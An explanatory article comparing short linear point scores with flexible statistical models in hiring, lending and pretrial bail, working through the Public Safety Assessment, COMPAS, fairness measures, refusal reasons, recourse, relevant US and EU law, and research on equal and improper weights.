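# Simple linear selection rules and flexible models in hiring, lending and bail

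## Selection rules, linear scores and flexible models

A selection rule is a procedure that uses the recorded facts about an applicant to decide whether to select them. Employers use selection rules to decide whom to interview or hire, lenders to decide which loans to approve, and courts to decide which arrested people may go home while their cases are pending. Some rules are short point scores that anyone can add up, while others are statistical models with too many parameters for anyone to read in full. People disagree about whether institutions should use only the short scores for such important decisions. The disagreement is largely about how much accuracy and fairness, if any, the short scores sacrifice.

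### What hiring, lending and bail have in common

In hiring, lending and bail, each applicant has features, which are recorded facts such as years in a trade, missed payments or earlier convictions. A person or a model uses these features to predict how the applicant would do if selected. Selection then depends on a cutoff or a fixed number of places. The later outcome is whether the new employee does the job well, the borrower repays or the defendant returns to court.

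Jia, Hanasusanto and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data*, treat hiring, lending and bail as a single mathematical problem. They always call the good outcome positive: the candidate is qualified, the borrower repays, or the defendant does not reoffend. "Selected" means hired, approved or released. Writing about bail often calls a new arrest the positive outcome instead, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

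With a fixed cutoff, the number of people selected varies. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, a study for the New Mexico courts, found that the same warning flag for violence was applied to 8 percent of the people assessed in Los Alamos County and 26 percent in Grant County. An employer with 20 interview slots instead fixes the number selected, so the cutoff is in effect the twentieth-highest score, and an applicant who would have passed in March can fail in June with the same CV. Jia and colleagues allow for something in between, with a maximum share of candidates who advance at each stage and a minimum share who get through at the end. Hiring usually has such stages because an interview reveals things about a candidate that the CV did not, and employers learn these things only about the candidates they interview.

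The outcome needs as much care as the prediction, because institutions mostly record a proxy for what they care about. In bail, the proxy for crime is arrest. In hiring, the proxy can be further from what the employer cares about. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants by how they played a set of online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people already in the role from that of random profiles in its database. Such a model predicts resemblance to current staff, which matches doing the job well only if the employer chose its examples well. In every setting, the outcome is also missing for the people the institution turned away.

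### The linear rule

A linear rule multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a cutoff. The rule selects an applicant if w·x + b > 0, where x is the list of the applicant's features, w is the list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum, and b is a constant that sets the cutoff. Suppose a lender gives 1 point for each year in the current job, subtracts 3 for each missed payment and requires a total above 2. Then w is (1, −3) and b is −2. An applicant with six years in the job and one missed payment gets 6 − 3 − 2 = 1, so the lender approves the loan. A second missed payment lowers the result to −2, and the lender refuses. Because the weights are fixed, one missed payment cancels three years in the job for every applicant, regardless of their other features.

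"Linear" means only that this rate of exchange is constant. People often confuse linearity with two other properties, but a rule can have any one of the three without the other two.

- *Linear* describes how the features combine. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The curve only ever rises, so a cutoff on the probability is also a cutoff on the sum, and the rule is still linear. With 400 features and weights such as 0.0173 it is linear and quite unreadable.
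- *Sparse* means that the rule uses only a few of the available features and gives all the others a weight of zero. A flow chart with three questions is sparse too, though it is not linear, because the answer to the first question decides what the second one will be.
- *Whole-number weights* make the addition easy. On its own this is a weaker restriction than it sounds: multiply 0.37 and 0.52 by 100, raise the cutoff by the same factor, and every weight is whole while the same people get through. The restriction bites only when the numbers must also be small.

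A scoring system has all three properties, and its weights are small enough to add by hand. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) makes the similar point that a linear model's complexity grows with the number and size of its nonzero weights.

### A worked example: the violence flag in bail

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a scoring system that many American judges see before they decide on pretrial release. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. From nine factors it yields a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent criminal activity. Age is the only demographic factor. The points behind the flag appear in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from the organisation that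 supports courts in using the tool:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Current violent offence | 2 |
| Current violent offence and aged 20 or younger | 1 more |
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 |
| One or two prior violent convictions | 1 |
| Three or more prior violent convictions | 2 |

The rule flags anyone with four or more of the seven possible points. A higher score means higher risk, the reverse of the convention above. To match that convention, we can subtract the points from 4 and count the person as selected if the result is above zero. In the notation of the linear rule, b is 4 and every weight is negative.

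A 19-year-old with no convictions is arrested for a violent offence while an earlier charge is pending. The offence adds 3 points at that age (2 plus 1 extra) and the pending charge adds 1, for a total of 4, which triggers the flag. A 21-year-old with the same record gets 2 + 1 = 3 points and no flag. Anyone can check this arithmetic and see what would have changed the result. The 19-year-old would have had 3 points without the pending charge, and the 21-year-old would have had 4 with a single old misdemeanour conviction.

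One point can matter a great deal. Each jurisdiction chooses for itself which release conditions the scores lead to, as Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) explain in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, describe the framework that Dane County, Wisconsin, used during a field experiment. It recommended cash bail automatically for anyone with the violence flag. For most other defendants it recommended release on a signature bond, which requires no money up front, so long as both of the other scores were below 5. The two defendants above have identical other scores. The pending charge puts each of them at 2 on the scale for missing court, and the pending charge together with an age of 22 or younger puts each of them at 4 on the scale for new arrests. So, unless the charge was on the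 county's list of serious violent offences, the framework would have recommended a signature bond for the 21-year-old and cash bail for the 19-year-old, and the whole difference comes from the one point for age. (The county has since changed its framework, and the judge was free to depart from it.)

A reader can add up a Public Safety Assessment score at a glance but may still need the manual to know what went into it. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) uses a person's age at arrest rather than at the time of the alleged offence. Two people who joined the same fight at 20 can therefore fall on different sides of the age cutoff if police arrest only one of them before age 21. The manual also lets each jurisdiction keep its own list of violent offences, and it counts a deferred prosecution as a pending charge but not a diversion programme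 that begins before any charge.

Any rule with a cutoff, not just a point score, gives different decisions to some nearly identical applicants. Coarse point scores make this abrupt jump easier to see and put more people right next to the cutoff.

The core requirements in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) prohibit scoring by hand, to avoid human error. Courts must use software, and each report must list the person's result on every factor, so in practice the short formula lets a defence lawyer check the computer's addition. The effect of age depends on the charge, because the extra point for youth counts only alongside a violent offence. The designers kept the rule linear by making "violent offence and 20 or younger" a feature of its own. A linear rule can include any dependence of this sort if someone specifies it in advance.

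### Flexible models, and additive models in between

A flexible model learns such combinations from the data without anyone specifying them. Boosted trees are a long series of small flow charts, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, with their outputs added together. In a lending model built this way, a missed payment might weigh heavily against a borrower with a short credit history and hardly at all against one with a long history. A neural network passes the features through layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a non-linear function to them. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) note in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* that a fully connected network in effect includes every possible interaction between features, so the effect of any single one gets lost. A language model, which is a neural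 network trained on text, can take in a CV or a loan file as written, and then there is no fixed list of features to which a reader could attach weights.

The last step is a cutoff, as in a point score. The pymetrics models gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the data that Bommasani and colleagues analysed, a score above 0.5 became "recommend" and a score below it became "do not recommend".

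Generalised additive models fall between linear rules and flexible models. They add up the features' contributions, as a linear rule does, but replace each fixed weight with a curve. The rule is to select if f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + b > 0, where each f is a function the software learns for a single feature. For instance, extra income might count strongly in an applicant's favour up to some level and make no difference beyond it, which a single weight cannot express. An analyst can plot each curve and read off what each feature contributed to a given person's score.

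In practice, software usually divides each continuous feature into bins, as *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains, so the curve becomes a step function, which can be written as a table of points for each bin. The PSA already contains such a table, with 0 points for no prior violent convictions, 1 for one or two, and 2 for three or more. Rounding the steps of an additive model to small whole numbers and keeping only a few features turns it into a scoring system.

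A plain additive model lacks interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to add functions of two features at a time and display each as a heat map. The PSA's extra point for a young person with a violent charge is one such two-feature term. How much leaving out interactions hurts performance varies. Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks on 430 datasets and found that neither consistently performed better, though the networks tended to do better with more data and more predictors.

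### Measuring accuracy and fairness

The usual measures all come from one table of counts. Suppose 200 people apply, 100 from each of two groups, and we know how each would turn out, including those the rule rejects.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would turn out well, selected | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Would turn out well, rejected | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Would turn out badly, selected | 8 | 12 | 20 |
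| Would turn out badly, rejected | 12 | 48 | 60 |

*Precision* is the share of selected people who turn out well. If 80 of 100 do, precision is 80 percent. Jia and colleagues choose it as the quantity to maximise because an employer or lender is affected by how the people it selects turn out. But precision doesn't measure how many good applicants were rejected. A bank that lent only to its ten safest applicants would have very high precision and would turn away nearly everybody who would have repaid.

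The two error rates provide the missing information. The *false negative rate* is the share rejected among people who would turn out well, here 40 of 120, or 33 percent. These errors mostly harm applicants. The *false positive rate* is the share selected among people who would turn out badly, here 20 of 80, or 25 percent. These errors harm the institution or the public.

*AUC* measures how well a score separates good cases from bad ones, without depending on a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who would turn out well has a better score than a randomly chosen person who would turn out badly, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the score only distinguishes selected from rejected, the AUC calculated from the table is 0.71, the average of the 67 percent of good cases selected and the 75 percent of bad cases rejected.

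*Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates across groups. The rule selects 64 percent of group A and 36 percent of group B, a disparity of 28 percentage points. *Equal opportunity* requires equal selection rates among the people who would turn out well. The rule selects 56 of the 80 such people in group A (70 percent) and 24 of the 40 in group B (60 percent), a disparity of 10 points. The two disparities differ because more members of group A would turn out well. A rule that made no mistakes would select 80 people from group A and 40 from group B, which satisfies equal opportunity but leaves a 40-point disparity in overall selection rates, so a rule can satisfy both measures for these groups only if it makes some mistakes.

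American employment guidelines compare selection rates using ratios rather than differences. Under the "four-fifths rule", a group's rate invites scrutiny if it is less than 0.8 times the most-selected group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. The result also depends on which applicants are pooled. Across all pymetrics applications, Bommasani and colleagues found selection rates of 52.5 percent for Black applicants and 58.3 percent for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When they tested each position separately, about one in ten failed for Black applicants.

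The PSA's violence flag shows another way that rare outcomes distort the measures. Severson and colleagues analysed 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico districts. No new violent activity followed in 95.3 percent of the 9,484 cases without a flag, or in 87.3 percent of the 1,388 cases with one. A court that released only the unflagged defendants would have had a precision of 95.3 percent, compared with about 94.3 percent if it had released everybody, so the high figure mostly reflects how rare new violent activity was. That court would also have released roughly 72 percent of the people who went on to new violent activity and jailed about 12 percent of those who did not. The flag's AUC was 0.584, which is poor by the benchmarks the study cites. The PSA's scores for missing court and for new arrests did better, at 0.713 and 0.678.

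### Who uses which in 2026

Hiring has moved furthest from scores that people can add up by hand. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that over 90 percent of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. The pymetrics models in their 2018–2022 data used high-dimensional records from 12 or 16 games. *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a MyPerfectResume survey of 1,000 hiring managers. In such surveys, "AI" can mean a point score or a language model, so the 73 percent figure is weak evidence of how many employers use flexible models.

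Lenders still widely use additive scorecards for credit risk, according to *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*. These scorecards divide each feature into bands and assign points to each band, so they closely resemble the binned additive model.

Point scores are well established in bail decisions. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, and the list in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* includes counties in California, North Carolina and South Dakota that adopted it in 2026. New Mexico had it in 12 of 13 judicial districts by December 2025. There are also other assessments. *2026 Criminal Justice and Civil Liberties* (2026), a set of slides on Hawaii's bail law, lists 23 other states under the use of pretrial risk assessment. *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026), from the R Street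 Institute, a think tank in Washington, urges states to require a validated assessment at the earliest bail decision, but never to let it be the sole basis for detention.

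## The case for requiring a rule that people can read

The best-known argument for readable models comes from Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to the common practice of using a model that nobody can read and then adding a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin argues that institutions should use a readable model from the start when a decision can seriously harm someone.

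The argument makes four claims about readability:

- A post-hoc explanation has to differ somewhere from the model it explains.
- People can find errors in the inputs and weights of a rule they can read.
- A person can contest a score that they can recompute.
- The public can debate weights that it can see.

The argument also assumes that readable models are usually about as accurate as other models, which has to be tested by measuring their accuracy. The argument isn't specific to linear rules. Rudin counts many kinds of model as readable, and one of the paper's main examples is a short list of if-then rules, which isn't linear. So some of the claims may support linear rules in particular, and others only rules that are short or published.

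### Why an explanation has to differ from the model

If a readable explanation matched the original model in every case, the institution could discard the model and use the explanation instead. So if the institution needs the unreadable model, the explanation must be wrong about it in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90 percent of applicants misdescribes it for the other 10 percent, and an applicant who can't run both can't tell which group they are in.

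An explanation can correctly predict a model's output and still give the wrong reasons for it. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a second model built to explain the first could reproduce many of its predictions from race. A defendant would then read that the model rated them high-risk for being Black, although race was never an input. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

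This reasoning holds for a second model that stands in for the whole of the first, but it doesn't rule out exact statements about a single case. A lender can check whether "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified" is true by running the model again, however complicated the model is. Rudin objects to these statements for a different reason. Several are usually true at once, and the useful one is whichever the applicant would find easiest to act on, which the lender doesn't know.

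A very long model can be designed so that each decision has a short, exact explanation. In one of Rudin's examples, a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as "at least four bad past trades" (credit accounts that went wrong) or "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The list could contain hundreds of conditions, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that they met. So the claim about explanations is a good argument against approximations, but not a reason to prefer a linear rule to any other model whose decisions can be explained exactly.

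### COMPAS and the dispute over its secrecy

Much of the debate has been about COMPAS, a set of risk scores from the company Northpointe that many American courts and prison systems have used. The scores run from 1 to 10 and draw on a 137-item questionnaire. Northpointe treats the calculation as a trade secret, but its documentation gives the general form, which *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reproduces. The violence score is a weighted sum in which age and age at first arrest have negative weights, and three subscales (history of violence, education and work, and past noncompliance) have positive weights.

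COMPAS is nominally a linear combination of a few subscales, but the public doesn't know the weights or how the answers form the subscales. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that are merely proprietary, and puts COMPAS in the second group because people could read it if Northpointe published it. The most famous black box in this debate is therefore an argument for publication, and it shows that making a formula linear does little on its own to guarantee that people can read it.

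In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked their records over the next two years. Of the people scored as likely to reoffend, 61 percent were arrested again. Black defendants were wrongly labelled future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, while white defendants were wrongly rated low-risk more often than Black defendants. After adjusting for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, the reporters found that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher-risk score for crime of any kind. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, disputed the analysis.

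Rudin and colleagues objected to the adjustment because it assumed that the score falls at a steady rate with age. To test this, they looked at the lowest score at each age. Someone with a first arrest and nothing else against them should have the lowest possible score for their age, and if the documentation is right, these lowest scores should lie on a straight line. The lowest raw general scores instead follow a curve, falling by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year up to age 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. After they subtracted this curve, adding race barely improved their predictions of the remaining score. They call the curve a conjecture, because they lacked the answers behind the subscales for education and work and for substance abuse, and only Northpointe could confirm it.

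Anyone who could read the formula could have seen how it used age and whether it used race. But publishing it would not have ended the dispute. Angwin and colleagues calculated the error rates from scores and outcomes, without knowing the formula's weights, and publication would not have changed those rates. People would also still have disagreed about whether the gap between Black and white defendants was unfair. Rudin and colleagues show that a rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, and for nobody else, also wrongly flags Black defendants more often, by about 10 percentage points. Black people assessed in Broward County had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white people. When a rule is this simple, people can at least argue about whether age should count.

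People can spot faults in a score more easily when they can see its weights. Rudin describes a 1928 parole score that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", and any reader can see what is wrong with that. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, but nobody outside the company can say how much the answer affects the score. The COMPAS risk scores also leave out the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it sensibly. With the Public Safety Assessment's table, a judge can see how much a violent charge counts.

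Visible weights can also mislead. If two features rise and fall together, software can move weight from one to the other with almost no loss of accuracy, so people may end up debating a weight that is an accident of the fitting. Rudin acknowledges this instability and treats it as freedom for experts to choose the version they prefer. Linearity makes the debate easier because each weight means the same thing for every applicant, but a published list of three if-then rules is just as open to criticism.

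### Finding errors and contesting a score

Longer questionnaires are more likely to contain typing errors. If staff enter each answer wrongly 1 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a 137-item COMPAS form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75 percent. For the nine factors of the Public Safety Assessment, it is about 9 percent. Only about 40 percent of COMPAS forms would contain two or more errors, so Rudin and colleagues overstate the problem when they suggest that almost every form could contain several at this rate. The risk of typing errors depends on the number of inputs, however the rule combines them.

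To challenge a decision successfully, a person has to find an error and show that it affected the result. Rudin and Ustun write in *Optimized Scoring Systems* that a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record, after an incorrect COMPAS calculation. He noticed the mistake on his form only after the refusal. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. With a published linear rule, he could have multiplied the error by its weight to find how much it changed his score. A published if-then list would have worked equally well, but with a published flexible model he would have needed someone to rerun the software.

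In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a defendant has a right to see more than the inputs to a risk score. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The COMPAS risk tool rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the sentencing judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because its calculation was secret. The court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have disputed any of the answers.

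That answer addresses errors in the inputs but not in the arithmetic, which is where Rodríguez got stuck. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did restrict how judges may use the score. The score must not be the determining factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community, and the report to the judge must carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population. Loomis lost, partly because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

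A readable rule helps only if somebody checks it. In a California case that Rudin and colleagues cite, someone entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a simple, transparent scoring system. The score came out too low, the court released the man, and he murdered a bystander before his trial. Defendants have reason to look only for errors that count against them, so prosecutors have to check too.

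### Turning a linear score into reasons for refusal

Linearity starts to matter when an institution has to explain why it refused someone. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 20 points, adds or subtracts points according to the table below, and approves anyone who ends with at least 13. To explain a refusal, the lender compares the applicant with a reference applicant, in this case a typical approved applicant.

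| Feature | Points | Reference applicant | Refused applicant | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current job, up to 15 | +1 each | 10 years: +10 | 6 years: +6 | 4 |
| Missed payments, past two years | −3 each | none: 0 | two: −6 | 6 |
| Loan applications, past six months | −2 each | one: −2 | two: −4 | 2 |
| Share of credit limit in use | −1 per 10 percent | 30 percent: −3 | 80 percent: −8 | 5 |
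| Total, with the starting 20 | | 25 | 8 | 17 |

The refused applicant loses w(r − x) points on each feature, where w is the feature's weight, r is the reference applicant's value and x is the refused applicant's. These losses add up to exactly the gap between the two applicants' totals. The lender sorts the losses and lists these reasons for the refusal: missed payments, high use of available credit, short time in current job, and recent loan applications.

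The order depends on the reference. If the lender compares the applicant with a perfect one, who has 15 years in the job and zeros everywhere else, the applicant loses 9 points for the job, 8 for credit use, 6 for missed payments and 4 for loan applications. Missed payments drop from first place to third, although the score and the refusal stay the same. Two lenders with identical scorecards could therefore send the same person different letters. Once a lender fixes the reference, however, there is only one possible order.

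When factors interact, there can be several answers even then. Suppose that in another model a record of missed payments alone lowers the score by 3 points, heavy credit use alone lowers it by 2, and the two together lower it by 10. The reference applicant has neither problem and the refused applicant has both. If we add the missed payments first, they account for 3 points and credit use for 7. If we add credit use first, it accounts for 2 points and the missed payments for 8. The main reason for the refusal therefore depends on the order. We could instead measure how much the applicant would regain by removing one problem, but that gives 8 points for the missed payments and 7 for credit use, a total of 15 when the loss was only 10. A widely used convention, the Shapley value, averages over all possible orders and gives 5.5 and 4.5. This is a reasonable way to divide the loss, but the division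 is set by the convention rather than the model.

The clean answer requires only that the model be additive, not that it be linear. A generalised additive model, which has a curve for each feature, also gives a separate loss for each feature, and the losses again sum to the gap. If-then conditions avoid the problem in another way, since any condition that the applicant met is a complete reason for the refusal. However, an applicant who met two conditions would have to fix both, so a letter that mentions only one could lead them to fix that one and still be refused.

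### Recourse

In the example, the biggest reason for the refusal is two missed payments, which the applicant can't undo. But the applicant still has recourse, which *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that they can alter. The applicant needs five more points, and could get them by paying the credit card down from 80 to 30 percent of the limit, or by paying it down to 50 percent and waiting until one of the two loan applications is more than six months old.

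Ustun and colleagues find the smallest such change by solving an optimisation problem. In the notation of the linear rule, they look for a list of changes a that minimises cost(a; x), subject to w·(x + a) + b passing the cutoff and to a belonging to A(x), the set of changes open to this person. The set A(x) excludes changes such as becoming younger, giving up a doctorate or holding a fractional number of credit cards. For one of their cost measures, they rank everyone on each feature and take the largest percentile shift the person would need on any feature. Because many of the changes are whole numbers or yes-or-no choices, they use integer-programming software, which took less than a tenth of a second per person. It returns the smallest change that works or a proof that no permitted change does.

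Their results show that a simple rule can still leave people with no way to reverse a refusal. On the records of 30,000 credit card customers, they trained a series of logistic regressions with increasing pressure to use fewer features. Prediction error hardly changed. The models with more features offered everyone some way to reverse a refusal, but as the number of features fell, more people had none. For those who still had a way, the median change they needed to make rose from 20 percentiles to 39. The sparser models had dropped features that people could change and still relied on whether a person had *ever* defaulted. Counting only recent defaults would have fixed this, but the lender would have had to run this sort of check to know that.

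The training data also affect how much refused applicants must change to be approved. When Ustun and colleagues left people under 35 out of the training data for another credit model, the median change a refused young adult needed was 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. Both models were linear and had the same approval rate.

A readable rule lets people see whether they have recourse, but it doesn't give them any. The violence flag in bail is an example, since a defendant can't change their age, the present charge or past convictions before the hearing. When no change would work, a linear rule makes that easy to prove. For non-linear models, Ustun and colleagues suggest searching a linear approximation near the person's own record, which may find a change but can't show that none exists. Exact searches are possible for some other models, such as trees, because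 their yes-or-no splits can also be encoded for a solver, but the problems get larger. A published linear rule also partly answers Rudin's worry that lenders don't know which change is easiest, because applicants can judge for themselves how hard each combination of changes would be.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to explain refusals. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires them to state the principal reasons specifically, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but says more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor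 counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

The sorted list of lost points fits these requirements almost perfectly. A lender with a flexible model can comply too, but it has to choose how to divide the loss between interacting features and be ready to defend the result as accurate. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular about these notices for lenders with complex algorithms, which it withdrew on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The NCLC, a consumer law organisation, says the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in the same withdrawal notice without questioning the content of any. The withdrawal did not change the duty to give reasons, which is in the regulation.

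European law gives people a right to a fuller explanation when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. The leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU's highest court. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment firm told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested very good credit.

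The CJEU held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied, however complex they were. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the firm to disclose a full scorecard, with the formula, the value of each factor for her and the bands behind those values. The CJEU instead suggested that it could be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which a firm can do with any kind of model. If a firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

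Lenders can't avoid these duties by buying the score from someone else. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the court had already ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those for hiring and assessing creditworthiness. Providers will have to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and people can oversee them, but the duties don't prescribe a type of model. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

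None of these laws requires a simple model. Rudin proposes two rules that would go further. The stricter one would bar institutions from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The weaker one would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The effect of either rule depends on how often a readable model performs equally well.

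## Why simple weights can predict nearly as well as complex models

A short point score drops some features, uses less precise weights, and leaves out the curves and interactions of a flexible model. The classic research on simple weights explains why less precise weights reduce accuracy so little. Leaving out curves and interactions has little effect on accuracy only when the outcome is noisy or each feature has roughly the same effect for everyone.

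### Changing the weights barely changes the ranking

Suppose a lender predicts repayment from years in the current job (x₁) and years at the current address (x₂). The lender standardises both features, rescaling each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.5. The best linear score is 2x₁ + x₂, but the lender uses x₁ + x₂.

- The best score has a variance of 4 + 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.
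- The equal-weight score has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.
- The covariance between the scores is 2 + 1 + (2 + 1) × 0.5 = 4.5.

The correlation between the two scores is therefore 4.5/√(7 × 3), or 0.98. The errors from the best weights are uncorrelated with both features, so the equal-weight score's correlation with repayment is 98 percent of the best score's. If the best score's correlation is 0.40, the equal-weight score's is 0.39.

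The loss is small because people who score high on one feature tend to score high on the other, so it matters little which one counts double. If the features were uncorrelated, the equal-weight score would keep 95 percent of the accuracy. But individual decisions are less stable than overall accuracy. If the scores are normally distributed and the lender approves half of all applicants, about 6 percent of applicants get a different decision when the weights change.

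Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, extended this reasoning to any number of features. If k uncorrelated features have best weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, giving each a weight of 0.5 explains k/48 less of the outcome's variance on average. (Wainer printed k/96, but the calculation omits the density of the uniform distribution.) With three features, the best weights would explain about 81 percent of the variance, and equal weights about 6 percentage points less. Wainer's general case for equal weights requires that every feature point in the right direction and that the features correlate positively with one another.

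Equal weights can even do better than estimated ones on new applicants, because weights estimated from a small sample partly fit its accidents. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), puts the threshold at 15 or 20 past cases per feature. "Improper" means that the weights don't come from fitting the outcome as well as possible. They might be equal, intuitive or even random. Dawes compared several methods by how well their predictions correlated with the outcome:

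| Outcome | People's judgement | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 graduate students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Only the sizes of the random weights were random, since the researchers had already decided whether each feature should count for or against. Regression did best by a wide margin on the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients for each of the 11 features. Equal weights did slightly better than regression on the grades data, which had nine students per feature. An employer with 60 past hires is closer to the grades case, while a bank with 100,000 past loans has little reason not to estimate its weights.

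Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, worked out the cost of simplification in terms of AUC. They treat the simple score as the full score plus a random error. If the full scores of good and bad cases follow normal distributions with equal variance, the simple rule's AUC is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(full AUC) / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the full scores within each class. If γ is 0.5, an AUC of 0.90 falls to 0.85. On 21 public datasets, rules with five features and whole-number weights from −3 to 3 had an average γ of 0.22, enough to lower an AUC of 0.70 to 0.68.

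Those full scores came from logistic regression, which is also linear, so the calculation measures how much predictive performance the rules lose by using fewer features and rounder weights, but not how much they lose by being linear. Random forests, which average many decision trees and can capture interactions between features, had a mean AUC of 0.92 on the same datasets, compared with 0.87 for the five-feature rules.

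### Formulas and expert judgement

People often defend simple scores by pointing out that they beat experts. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed studies that compared clinicians with statistical formulas. According to Dawes, by 1965 Meehl could cite only one study that favoured the clinicians, and another psychologist immediately disputed it.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a later review of 136 studies, found that mechanical prediction, meaning any fixed procedure, was on average about 10 percent more accurate than expert judgement. Experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), the main review for hiring and university admissions, found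 that combining information by formula rather than by judgement improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50 percent. Judgement was less accurate even when the experts knew the job and the organisation.

In a study that Dawes describes, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74 percent of the firms correctly. Predictions based on the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were 80 percent correct, and only nine officers did better.

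One reason is that a formula produces the same result for the same file every time, while a person's judgement varies with mood and with the previous case. Linear models fitted to experts' own judgements have usually predicted the outcome better than the experts themselves.

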